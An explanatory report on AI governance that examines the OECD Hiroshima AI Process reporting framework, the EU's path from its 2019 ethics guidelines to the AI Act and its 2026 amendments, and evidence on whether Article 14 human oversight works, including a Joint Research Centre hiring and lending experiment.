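On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which it meant to be easier for small companies. The framework has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups, and mixes tick-boxes with written answers. It distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that use AI. It also covers AI agents, which can use tools such as a web browser or a payment system.

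Some of the new questions are closer to real decisions. Organisations must explain how they decide that a severe risk is "unreasonable", who can approve a release, and what evidence that person needs. Those with AI agents must tick which controls they apply, and "not currently implemented" is an option. But organisations don't have to say whether anyone with the authority to approve a release has ever refused one, which outsiders would most like to know.

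Other boxes require less of companies. Under safeguards for lawful use of training data, an organisation can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, or that it prepares data through a "transformative" process. Both terms come from American arguments about fair use, so a company can report its legal defence as a safeguard.

The questions also no longer use the term "human-centric". In the first version, the OECD asked whether an organisation prioritised "trustworthy and human-centric AI" in support of the UN's development goals. The nearest question in version 2.0 is about projects with "societal or public benefits". A company can now complete the questionnaire without considering whether its AI is human-centric.

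### Who reports

The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025. Organisations submitted another 31 between June and September 2026 under the new version, and the OECD published four more in November. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported in both years, as has a private school in South Korea. Other participants include consultancies and the operator of the Paris metro, although the G7 addressed the code to developers of the most advanced systems.

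Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had reported again by the end of November 2026. Amazon and SoftBank had not, although both were among the more than 50 organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 when it launched in Paris (OECD, 2026). Fewer than half of those that pledged had reported by the end of November. Some may still do so, as the OECD has moved the deadline for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. Meta and Mistral AI, which helped develop the questionnaire, had never published a report.

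This participation record is a small test of how strongly voluntary promises bind organisations. Filling in a questionnaire is much easier than cancelling a product, yet many organisations that publicly promised to do it were late, most likely because nothing happens to those that miss the deadline.

### Why companies take part

In *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) asked participants why they took part. In April and May 2025 they interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the others were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. Most interviewees had written their company's report, and they spoke anonymously as individuals. The researchers could not arrange interviews with the other eight organisations, which included Anthropic.

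The interviewees were writing for five audiences. Some wanted to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms. Others addressed governments, hoping to influence regulation or show that they were ready for it. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for their customers, and several wanted the general public to trust them. Many also valued the effect on their own staff, because collecting answers from separate departments meant those departments had to agree on who was responsible for what.

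That internal effect is the best evidence that reporting changes anything. Participants also described it to the OECD, according to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. However, most of the people who reported these benefits had done the work themselves and had reason to think it worthwhile. The effort also varied a lot. Some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, which is unlikely to reveal a problem with a product.

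A larger study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), came close to measuring the effect. The team came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group for digital rights. They read 24 of the 2025 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and carried out some interviews. The survey received 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group. Respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they don't represent AI companies in general. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and donate to Brookings, though the study is critical enough that this doesn't seem to have softened it.

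In the survey, Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had submitted a report whether doing so had helped change their internal policies. Respondents could answer yes, maybe or no, but Bogen and colleagues don't publish how many chose each. Those counts would have been the most useful numbers in the study, although an organisation can change its policies without changing its products.

The evidence that companies use the reports as a signal is clearer. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of the reports at a stakeholder meeting, some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and lead them to chase the score. That worry is reasonable, since any system that scores disclosure will reward companies for being good at it. But buyers need to compare companies to tell which is more careful, and Bogen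 and colleagues suspect that companies may resist comparison where it would expose gaps in their practices.

The benefit can arrive before a company's report is published. OpenText, a Canadian software company, announced on 29 May 2026, the day after the launch, that it had joined the reporting framework. The OECD published the company's report on 2 October. In the announcement, OpenText's chief executive says the company has been building the foundation for trust in AI for 35 years and calls taking part "a natural extension of that commitment" (OpenText, 2026). By the company's own account, then, joining did not require a change of direction.

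### What a reader can learn from the reports

The 2025 reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the tests worked. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which the companies can edit later. Large developers of general-purpose models, which face the most public scrutiny, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed to documents they had already published.

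Most organisations also failed to separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. If a company writes that its governance process includes independent review of high-risk systems, a reader cannot tell whether any reviews have taken place or the company only hopes to start them. The reports are therefore weak evidence even for claims about process. They are also hard to use against a company, because if a critic finds that no review took place, the company may reply that it was describing a plan.

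The questionnaire was partly to blame. Many of the 39 questions took the form "does your organisation do this?", and companies replied that they did. On privacy, for instance, they tended to say they had policies without describing what they did to keep personal details out of training data. Respondents were also confused about whether to describe a particular system or the whole company. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed the two, and one focused on models.

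*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito of the OECD, analysed 20 submissions in September 2025 and compared how organisations approached each of the seven themes. Like the other studies, it depends on the companies' own accounts. The OECD has since published two posts on the 31 reports from 2026. The first, *Inside AI risk management*, describes the reports as evidence of how organisations turn their commitments into practice, but the reports are unverified, so they only show what organisations are willing to state publicly.

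According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and 20 of those report specific ways of identifying risks. Eight assess the tools and data an agent can reach as well as the model. One firm with fewer than ten employees asks what each AI tool "could do without human action", a good question that might well lead it to remove some of a tool's access.

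However, companies with very different practices can tick the same box. The box for human oversight of agents covers approval requirements, escalation paths and interruption interfaces. One company that ticks it might require a person to approve every payment an agent makes, while another might only give users a stop button, which they have no reason to press until after the payment has gone through. Companies can describe their practices in their written answers, and the next OECD analysis will be useful mainly if they do.

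### Do business customers use the reports?

Organisations that buy AI might have more influence over developers than the public does. Some of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed wrote their reports for these customers, who could use them to assess suppliers and decide what to buy. A report could also help a customer and a supplier agree on who is responsible for what. If customers refused to buy from companies with poor reports, those companies would lose sales even though the code is voluntary.

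There is little sign yet that these reports influence purchases. Neither Ema and colleagues nor Bogen and colleagues describe a purchase that depended on one. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large customers start favouring suppliers with good reports, which suggests that this is not yet common. They also found that organisations that use AI were largely unfamiliar with the framework.

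Even a customer who knew about the reports might not get much from them. A hospital choosing between two suppliers of software that drafts notes from doctors' appointments, for example, would need to know how often each product invents a symptom, whether the supplier trains on patients' data, and how quickly it would report a fault. The hospital would learn from typical 2025 reports that both suppliers test their systems and have a privacy policy. It would have to ask each supplier for the rest, and put the answers in a contract if it wanted to rely on them.

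### Has any company changed a product because of the code?

No report or study examined here names a product that a company changed or dropped because of the G7 code.

Anthropic's 2025 report is ten pages long, and most of its answers refer readers to the company's website. On the question about human-centric AI, Anthropic (2025) refers to its work on public benefit and to Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. That method does shape how a model behaves, but Anthropic introduced it in 2022, the year before the G7 wrote its code.

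Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives much fuller answers, in 60 pages. In the section on identifying risks, the company promises to pause the development and deployment of a model if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Such a pause would be a constraint, but the promise comes from Microsoft's own Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft also says that in 2024 it began testing whether its systems generate election-critical information or reproduce protected material such as song lyrics, but it doesn't attribute either change to the code. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) similarly explains its approach to risk through its own Preparedness Framework, under which its most capable models need extra safeguards.

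Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports and cite no cancelled or altered product either, though they were not specifically looking for one. The lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist, because the OECD never asked companies about abandoned systems and a company may want to keep such decisions private. But a public report on responsible conduct would be an obvious place for a company to take credit for such a decision.

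The code therefore has no demonstrated effect on any particular product. It may have led some companies to organise themselves better, and a company that knows who can stop a release is more likely to stop one. To show that this had happened, a company would need to publish a decision and the reason for it, which version 2.0 does not require.

There are also signs that companies were responding to EU legislation. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), an article on the OECD's analysis for the regulatory news service MLex, highlighted the emphasis companies placed on EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some companies used the form about the voluntary code to describe how they were preparing for binding EU rules.

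## How did the EU turn "human-centric" into law?

The EU rules that companies mentioned in their G7 reports also began as a voluntary document. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted guidelines on AI ethics rather than a new statute. Six years later the EU had a statute that carries large fines and lists human-centric AI among its aims in the first article.

### Why the Commission began with ethics

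*The European Union's AI Act*, by Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, describes the politics behind the guidelines. Smuha coordinated the expert group that wrote them, and Yeung was a member. By their account, the Commission feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and wanted more investment in AI. But public anxiety was growing, especially after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy accused of using Facebook data to manipulate voters. The Commission decided to turn European values into a selling point. It also had reasons to avoid a new law. The GDPR had only just taken effect, and industry warned that regulation would stifle innovation.

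The Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write voluntary guidelines for companies. In *No red lines*, a 2019 news article, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Another three came from lobbying associations, so industry held half the seats. Only four members were specialists in ethics, and ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Three members had ties to the software company SAP, including the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on its supervisory board.

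### How the red lines disappeared

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger says that many industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document, and that the word "non-negotiable" was deleted too.

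Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, gave a similar account. She said industry members played down the risks of AI, and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment. The Commission endorsed the guidelines on the day the group published them. The previous December, before Metzinger and Pachl complained, its digital commissioner, Mariya Gabriel, had said the guidelines were meant to ensure "in practice" that AI upholds fundamental rights, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Have your say*.

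The public draft of 18 December 2018 supports part of their account. In the executive guidance of its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence told developers to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), these included identification without consent, covert AI, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. All four of Metzinger's subjects were still in the draft, but as concerns, and the group admitted that it had not reached consensus on them. The treatment was mild. On identification, according to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019), the experts did not call for a halt but wanted developers to invent new ways for people to give verified consent.

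The consultation on the draft then drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The list already had its softer heading when the consultation opened, so at least some of the softening happened inside the group. The final guidelines of April 2019 kept the concerns. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reported that the experts wanted any citizen scoring to be transparent and fair, and people to be able to challenge their scores.

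Pressure for cuts came from academics as well as industry. The group reduced the draft's section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave if the section stayed.

The final text also kept a weaker version of the red line. The experts wrote that if a developer finds no ethically acceptable trade-off between competing principles, development should not proceed in that form. As with the G7 code's strongest sentence, the developer decides when this applies.

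Metzinger accused companies and politicians of ethics washing, but his view of the guidelines was mixed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* excerpts an article in which he calls them "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. The mathematician Häggström (2019) quotes him in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* as praising their "legal anchoring in European fundamental values".

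There is a reasonable defence of dropping the red lines, though no member who opposed them seems to have made it publicly. The fifty-two appointees had no democratic mandate to prohibit anything, and companies could have ignored a ban in a voluntary document. Metzinger himself wanted rules with full democratic legitimacy. But the guidelines took time away from work on legislation. The same experts were supposed to advise on it, and Klöver and Fanta report that those talks stopped in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late.

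### Seven requirements

The draft had ten requirements for trustworthy AI. The group merged most of them and added one, on society and the environment. Smuha and Yeung list the result:

1. Human agency and oversight, including an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.
2. Technical robustness and safety, including accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack.
3. Privacy and data governance, including the quality of training data.
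4. Transparency, which covers tracing and explaining what a system did.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including accessibility and the involvement of people the system affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being.
7. Accountability, including audits, reports of harm and redress.

The group also rewrote its definition of human-centric AI. The draft described an approach aimed at "increasing citizen's well-being", and the final version added respect for fundamental rights. In the same few months, the experts dropped the language of prohibition and tied the label more closely to law.

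### From guidelines to the AI Act

The expert group wanted more than voluntary guidelines. In June 2019 it published a second set of recommendations, for governments, which received much less attention. Smuha and Yeung report that the group asked for new legal safeguards, mandatory use of the guidelines in the public sector, and a precautionary approach to AI with "unacceptable" risks. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised legislation on AI. Smuha and Yeung think we will never know whether the recommendations prompted her promise.

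The Commission's first outline, a White Paper of February 2020, disappointed members of the group. It proposed duties for high-risk systems, based on the seven requirements, but no category of unacceptable AI. Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had published the paper without waiting for the group's final results. They concluded that the ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They welcomed the plan to check high-risk systems before sale, which they considered the paper's strongest proposal.

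The Commission brought back bans in its April 2021 proposal, which divided AI systems by risk and prohibited a few practices. By then dozens of civil society organisations, coordinated by the digital rights network EDRi, had asked the Commission in an open letter to put red lines in the law. National governments then narrowed the definition of AI and added exceptions, while the European Parliament added prohibitions. Parliament and the governments adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

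### What the aim in Article 1 can do

The aims in Article 1 are to improve the EU's internal market, "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. As in Japan's law, the term "human-centric" appears alongside the aim of getting people to use more AI.

A law's stated aim affects how courts read the rest of it, because the EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's purpose as well as its wording and context. For example, an employer might argue that software for detecting burnout from employees' faces falls under the medical exception to the ban on emotion recognition at work. The word "medical" could perhaps cover this, but a judge who considers the ban's purpose would have reason to read the exception narrowly. The Commission reads it narrowly in its guidelines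 on the prohibitions, although these do not bind the courts.

But nobody can enforce the aim by itself. A regulator can fine a company only for breaching a specific duty or ban, not for having an insufficiently human-centric chatbot. The employer could also quote Article 1, which lists supporting innovation as an aim too.

Scholars disagree about how much weight the protective aims carry. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, calls Article 1 a "normative compass" and concludes that courts must interpret every later rule through fundamental rights. Smuha and Yeung think the Act puts the market first and protection of the public last. The Act's main legal basis favours their reading, because Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market.

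The label also appears in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which do not create duties. According to one recital, AI "should be a human-centric technology" with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being (reproduced by Springlex, 2024). The expert group had used nearly the same phrase about well-being in its 2018 draft. *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements and calls them "non-binding ethical principles" (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

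Parliament had tried to give those principles more force. Its June 2023 text included an article requiring everyone the Act covers to make their "best efforts" to follow a set of general principles, in the name of a human-centric European approach. The duty would have been weak, but it would have applied to every AI system within the Act's scope. The negotiators left the article out, so the principles appear only in the recital and the label itself is not binding.

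### Which red lines came back?

The table compares the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the Act with the four examples from Metzinger's workshops. The source for the current wording of Article 5 is the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the latest changes.

| Red line from the workshops | Treatment in the Act | Main limits |
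|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Ban on scoring people over time by their behaviour or personality, for companies as well as governments | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| Identifying people by facial recognition | Ban on live identification by police in public places, and on building face databases by untargeted scraping | Police may look for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in listed serious crimes |
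| AI that conceals what it is | No ban, but providers must make sure people know that they are dealing with AI | No notice needed where this is obvious, and an exception for fighting crime |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing | The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

Under the Act's conditions on scoring, a letting agency that rejects tenants because of a score based on their social media posts would probably break the law, because the posts have nothing to do with paying rent. A bank can still score applicants on their record of repaying loans, although the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk.

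The exceptions for facial recognition were the most contested part of the negotiations. Parliament wanted an unconditional ban but did not get one. The police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without it and request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and only in countries whose national law allows it. Smuha and Yeung object that the exceptions still give governments a reason to install the cameras. Once the cameras are in place, a government can more easily extend their use. The law classes identifying people from recordings afterwards as high-risk but does not ban it.

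Article 5 also covers subjects that were not among Metzinger's examples, including harmful manipulation, exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, inferring race or sexual orientation from biometric data, and using only a profile of someone to predict that they will commit a crime. The Japanese guidelines depend mostly on what the company intends, but the EU's ban on manipulation covers certain techniques if they have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. A company whose AI companion messages lonely customers could not escape the ban by saying that it only wanted more subscriptions. However, a regulator would have to show that the techniques were subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

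It is difficult to say whether the abandoned red lines led to these bans. Their subjects overlap, and the expert group asked for a precautionary approach in 2019, but the Commission ignored that request in the White Paper. Campaigners were also pressing for bans before the 2021 proposal, and Parliament added several more in 2023. The workshops may have helped people agree on which practices to argue about, but political pressure seems to better explain why the arguments ended in law.

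### Which requirements became duties?

The seven requirements most clearly influenced the rules for high-risk systems. The Act lists eight areas in which AI uses can be high-risk, such as hiring, education, credit and benefits, law enforcement and migration. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices is also high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

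| Requirement of 2019 | Duty for high-risk systems | What stayed voluntary or went to other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). Some deployers must assess its effects on fundamental rights | Wider advice on protecting people's autonomy |
| Robustness and safety | Manage risks (Article 9) and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Very little |
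| Privacy and data governance | Use suitable and representative data (Article 10) | Privacy, which remains mostly a matter for the GDPR |
| Transparency | Keep documentation and logs, and tell deployers what the system can and cannot do (Articles 11 to 13) | Most explanations to the public, apart from a right to have some individual decisions explained |
| Diversity and fairness | Check data for bias (Article 10) and meet accessibility rules | Involving affected people in design |
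| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Nearly all of it, through voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Run a quality management system (Article 17) and assess the product against the rules before sale | Most routes to compensation |

The requirement on society and the environment, which the group added after the 2018 draft, is the one that legislators left almost entirely voluntary. Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document the models' energy use, but the Act does not limit it.

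The guidelines also covered every AI system, whereas these duties apply only to the listed uses. A provider can decide that a system on the list falls outside the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk. The provider has to justify this decision, and the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Even so, a company with a financial interest in the answer makes the first assessment.

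### Who enforces the Act, and with what penalties?

The highest fines, for breaking Article 5, can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk duties, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%. For giving the authorities misleading information, it is 7.5 million euros or 1%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so some of the most important users of high-risk AI, such as police forces and benefits offices, may face smaller fines or none.

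National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes unsafe products from sale, enforce most of the Act. They can order a company to correct or withdraw an AI system, which may matter more than the fine to a company with one main product. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

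People who believe someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But the Act itself gives them no right to compensation, so they would have to sue for it under other laws. Smuha and Yeung are sceptical about the whole arrangement because it relies so heavily on providers checking themselves, without adequate oversight.

### The 2026 changes

The high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also extended the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2028, for providers whose AI is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift.

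The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which it blames on late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The standards matter because the duties are general. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how to measure that. If the company follows the EU's official standards, the authorities presume that it has complied.

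The European standards bodies missed their first deadline for those standards in April 2025 and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By October 2026 the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. If the duties had started on time, companies would have had to pay lawyers and consultants to guess what the rules meant, and small firms would have found this hardest.

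Parliament approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The legislators say simplification will not reduce protection. Many civil society groups had opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of rights.

The objection is strong for high-risk systems. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027 will not be protected by the Act's duties on bias or oversight, although discrimination law and the GDPR still apply. The effects may also outlast the delay, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A later start probably exempts more systems.

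Some duties also became weaker, including one that was already in force. Since February 2025, organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, and don't have to guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, is therefore not quite right to claim that the amending law rolled back nothing already in force. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems in products will count as high-risk.

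Other critics think the changes did too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly postpone the requirements. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, legislators will face the same argument for another delay. The case for postponement was sound in 2026, but it depends on the standards bodies finishing their work.

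The same law also amended the Act to ban AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked pictures from ordinary photographs.

The ban also covers apps that were not designed for abuse. A company may not market a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Those precautions might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Companies may still develop the technical ability to produce the images. The ban on sexual images of adults does not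 apply to cartoons or to images of people who have explicitly consented.

Japan's minister responded to the same problem with existing criminal law first and official advice second, whereas the EU made the toolmaker responsible for its design choices. Legislators justified the ban by citing human dignity and personal autonomy, which are also central to the human-centric label, but said they were acting now because these apps were spreading.

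### How much of the Act comes from the label?

The Act's enforcement system comes from product-safety law. The provider assesses its own product, or for some products pays an outside body to do so, then documents the result, attaches a CE mark and monitors the product after sale. Smuha and Yeung point out that the EU already regulated toys, radio equipment and medical devices this way. Manufacturers of heart monitors had to manage risks and keep technical files long before AI guidelines existed. The Act would probably have had similar duties on risk management, documentation and quality control without the "human-centric" label.

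The prohibitions owe more to fundamental rights. Pavlidis connects the limits on live facial recognition to the rights to privacy, data protection and free assembly in the EU's Charter. He also compares the limits with a 2014 judgment, *Digital Rights Ireland*, in which the Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store data about everyone's communications. The Charter and the judgment are both older than the expert group.

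The guidelines mainly influenced which subjects the high-risk duties cover. The European Commission has described the seven requirements as guiding its AI legislation, and their close match with the duties makes that credible. But their influence is hard to separate from that of existing law, because the GDPR already covered data and automated decisions, and discrimination law covered unequal treatment.

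Human oversight is the duty most likely to owe something to the "human-centric" label. Machinery law has long required emergency stop buttons, and the GDPR lets people ask for human intervention after certain automated decisions. Neither required manufacturers to design a system so that the person in charge could understand its limits, notice when it was going wrong and overrule its decisions about other people. The expert group put human oversight first on its list of requirements in 2019, and from December 2027 it will be a condition of selling a hiring or credit-scoring system in the EU.

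## Has the label changed how AI systems are designed?

Human oversight is the part of the human-centric label that is easiest to turn into product features. Developers can't build dignity as a feature, but they can add a screen that explains a score or a button that stops the system. Even if a company adds these features because of the label, they might make no difference to the people the system judges.

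### What Article 14 asks a provider to build

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table below applies them to an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight. In the example, a company uses software trained on 1,000 earlier applicants to score job applicants from 0 to 100 on their recorded interview answers. The right-hand column suggests what the provider might build, though the Act does not require these particular features.

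| The overseer must be able to | What the provider of the interview software might build |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies | A list of the groups it scores less reliably, such as people with strong accents, and an alert when scores shift suddenly |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | A screen that hides the score until the recruiter has watched the interview |
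| Interpret the output correctly | Reasons for each score, with a margin of error |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to change a result and reopen a rejection |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A control that halts scoring without losing applications |

Article 14 lets the provider leave some of this out of the software and instead identify measures for the deployer, in this case the employer, to carry out. The provider could leave the product unchanged and write in the manual that recruiters should watch a sample of interviews. The overseer's abilities also need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the situation.

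Article 14 of the EU AI Act is much more definite about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it. A product team can build this rule into the system by locking the next step until two people have confirmed the match. However, EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

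*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires only that someone be able to override the system, not that anyone be present. The deployer has a separate duty to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. The provider therefore makes an override possible, and the deployer decides how many cases each person has to check in a day.

Specialists in human-computer interaction criticised the Act's wording before the law was final. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, welcomed the Act as a call for human-centred AI but found its central terms underdefined. For example, the Act requires providers to give information about a system's accuracy and limits but doesn't specify how detailed it should be.

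### The unfinished standard

Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to fill in the detail. In October 2025 they agreed to speed up the work: if national members respond well to a draft, the bodies can publish it without a formal vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The standard on human oversight is still behind schedule. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

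The contents list of the draft from DIN is more specific than the Act. It includes clauses on how quickly a person must react, overloaded overseers, and systems where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, alerts that prompt someone to step in, and review after the event. It has separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and bringing the system to a safe state.

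Another clause, on testing for automation bias, could change products more than the rest. A provider can add an override button quickly, but a test with real users might show that nobody presses it. The clause's effect depends on what counts as passing, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies as an open problem because there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

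An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but proving that automation bias affected a particular decision is harder. To show that a score swayed a recruiter, a regulator would need to know who the recruiter should have chosen, and people disagree about what a fair choice is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. Companies may therefore concentrate on the stop button.

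No regulator has enforced Article 14 against a hiring system, because the duties for those systems do not apply until December 2027. Companies may well be redesigning products already, but the record examined here contains no product that a provider changed because of the article. Of the cases in this section, it still has the best prospects of affecting design, because violations will eventually carry a fine.

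### Do overseers catch bad decisions?

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, raised doubts about the approach before the Act passed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also argued that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge instead of defending the algorithm. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

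The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, then ran one of the largest tests of oversight. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began in February 2023 by having 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. They added up as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a small loan, which grew, and chose how much to repay.

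The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

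The professionals had much of what Article 14 calls for. They could see how each characteristic affected the AI's grade, and they were free to ignore the grade. The researchers told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, yet they were just as likely to follow it as those using the fair model were to follow theirs. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

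Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. The professionals ignored a lot of the AI's good advice, but its bad advice still influenced them enough to change whom they discriminated against. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

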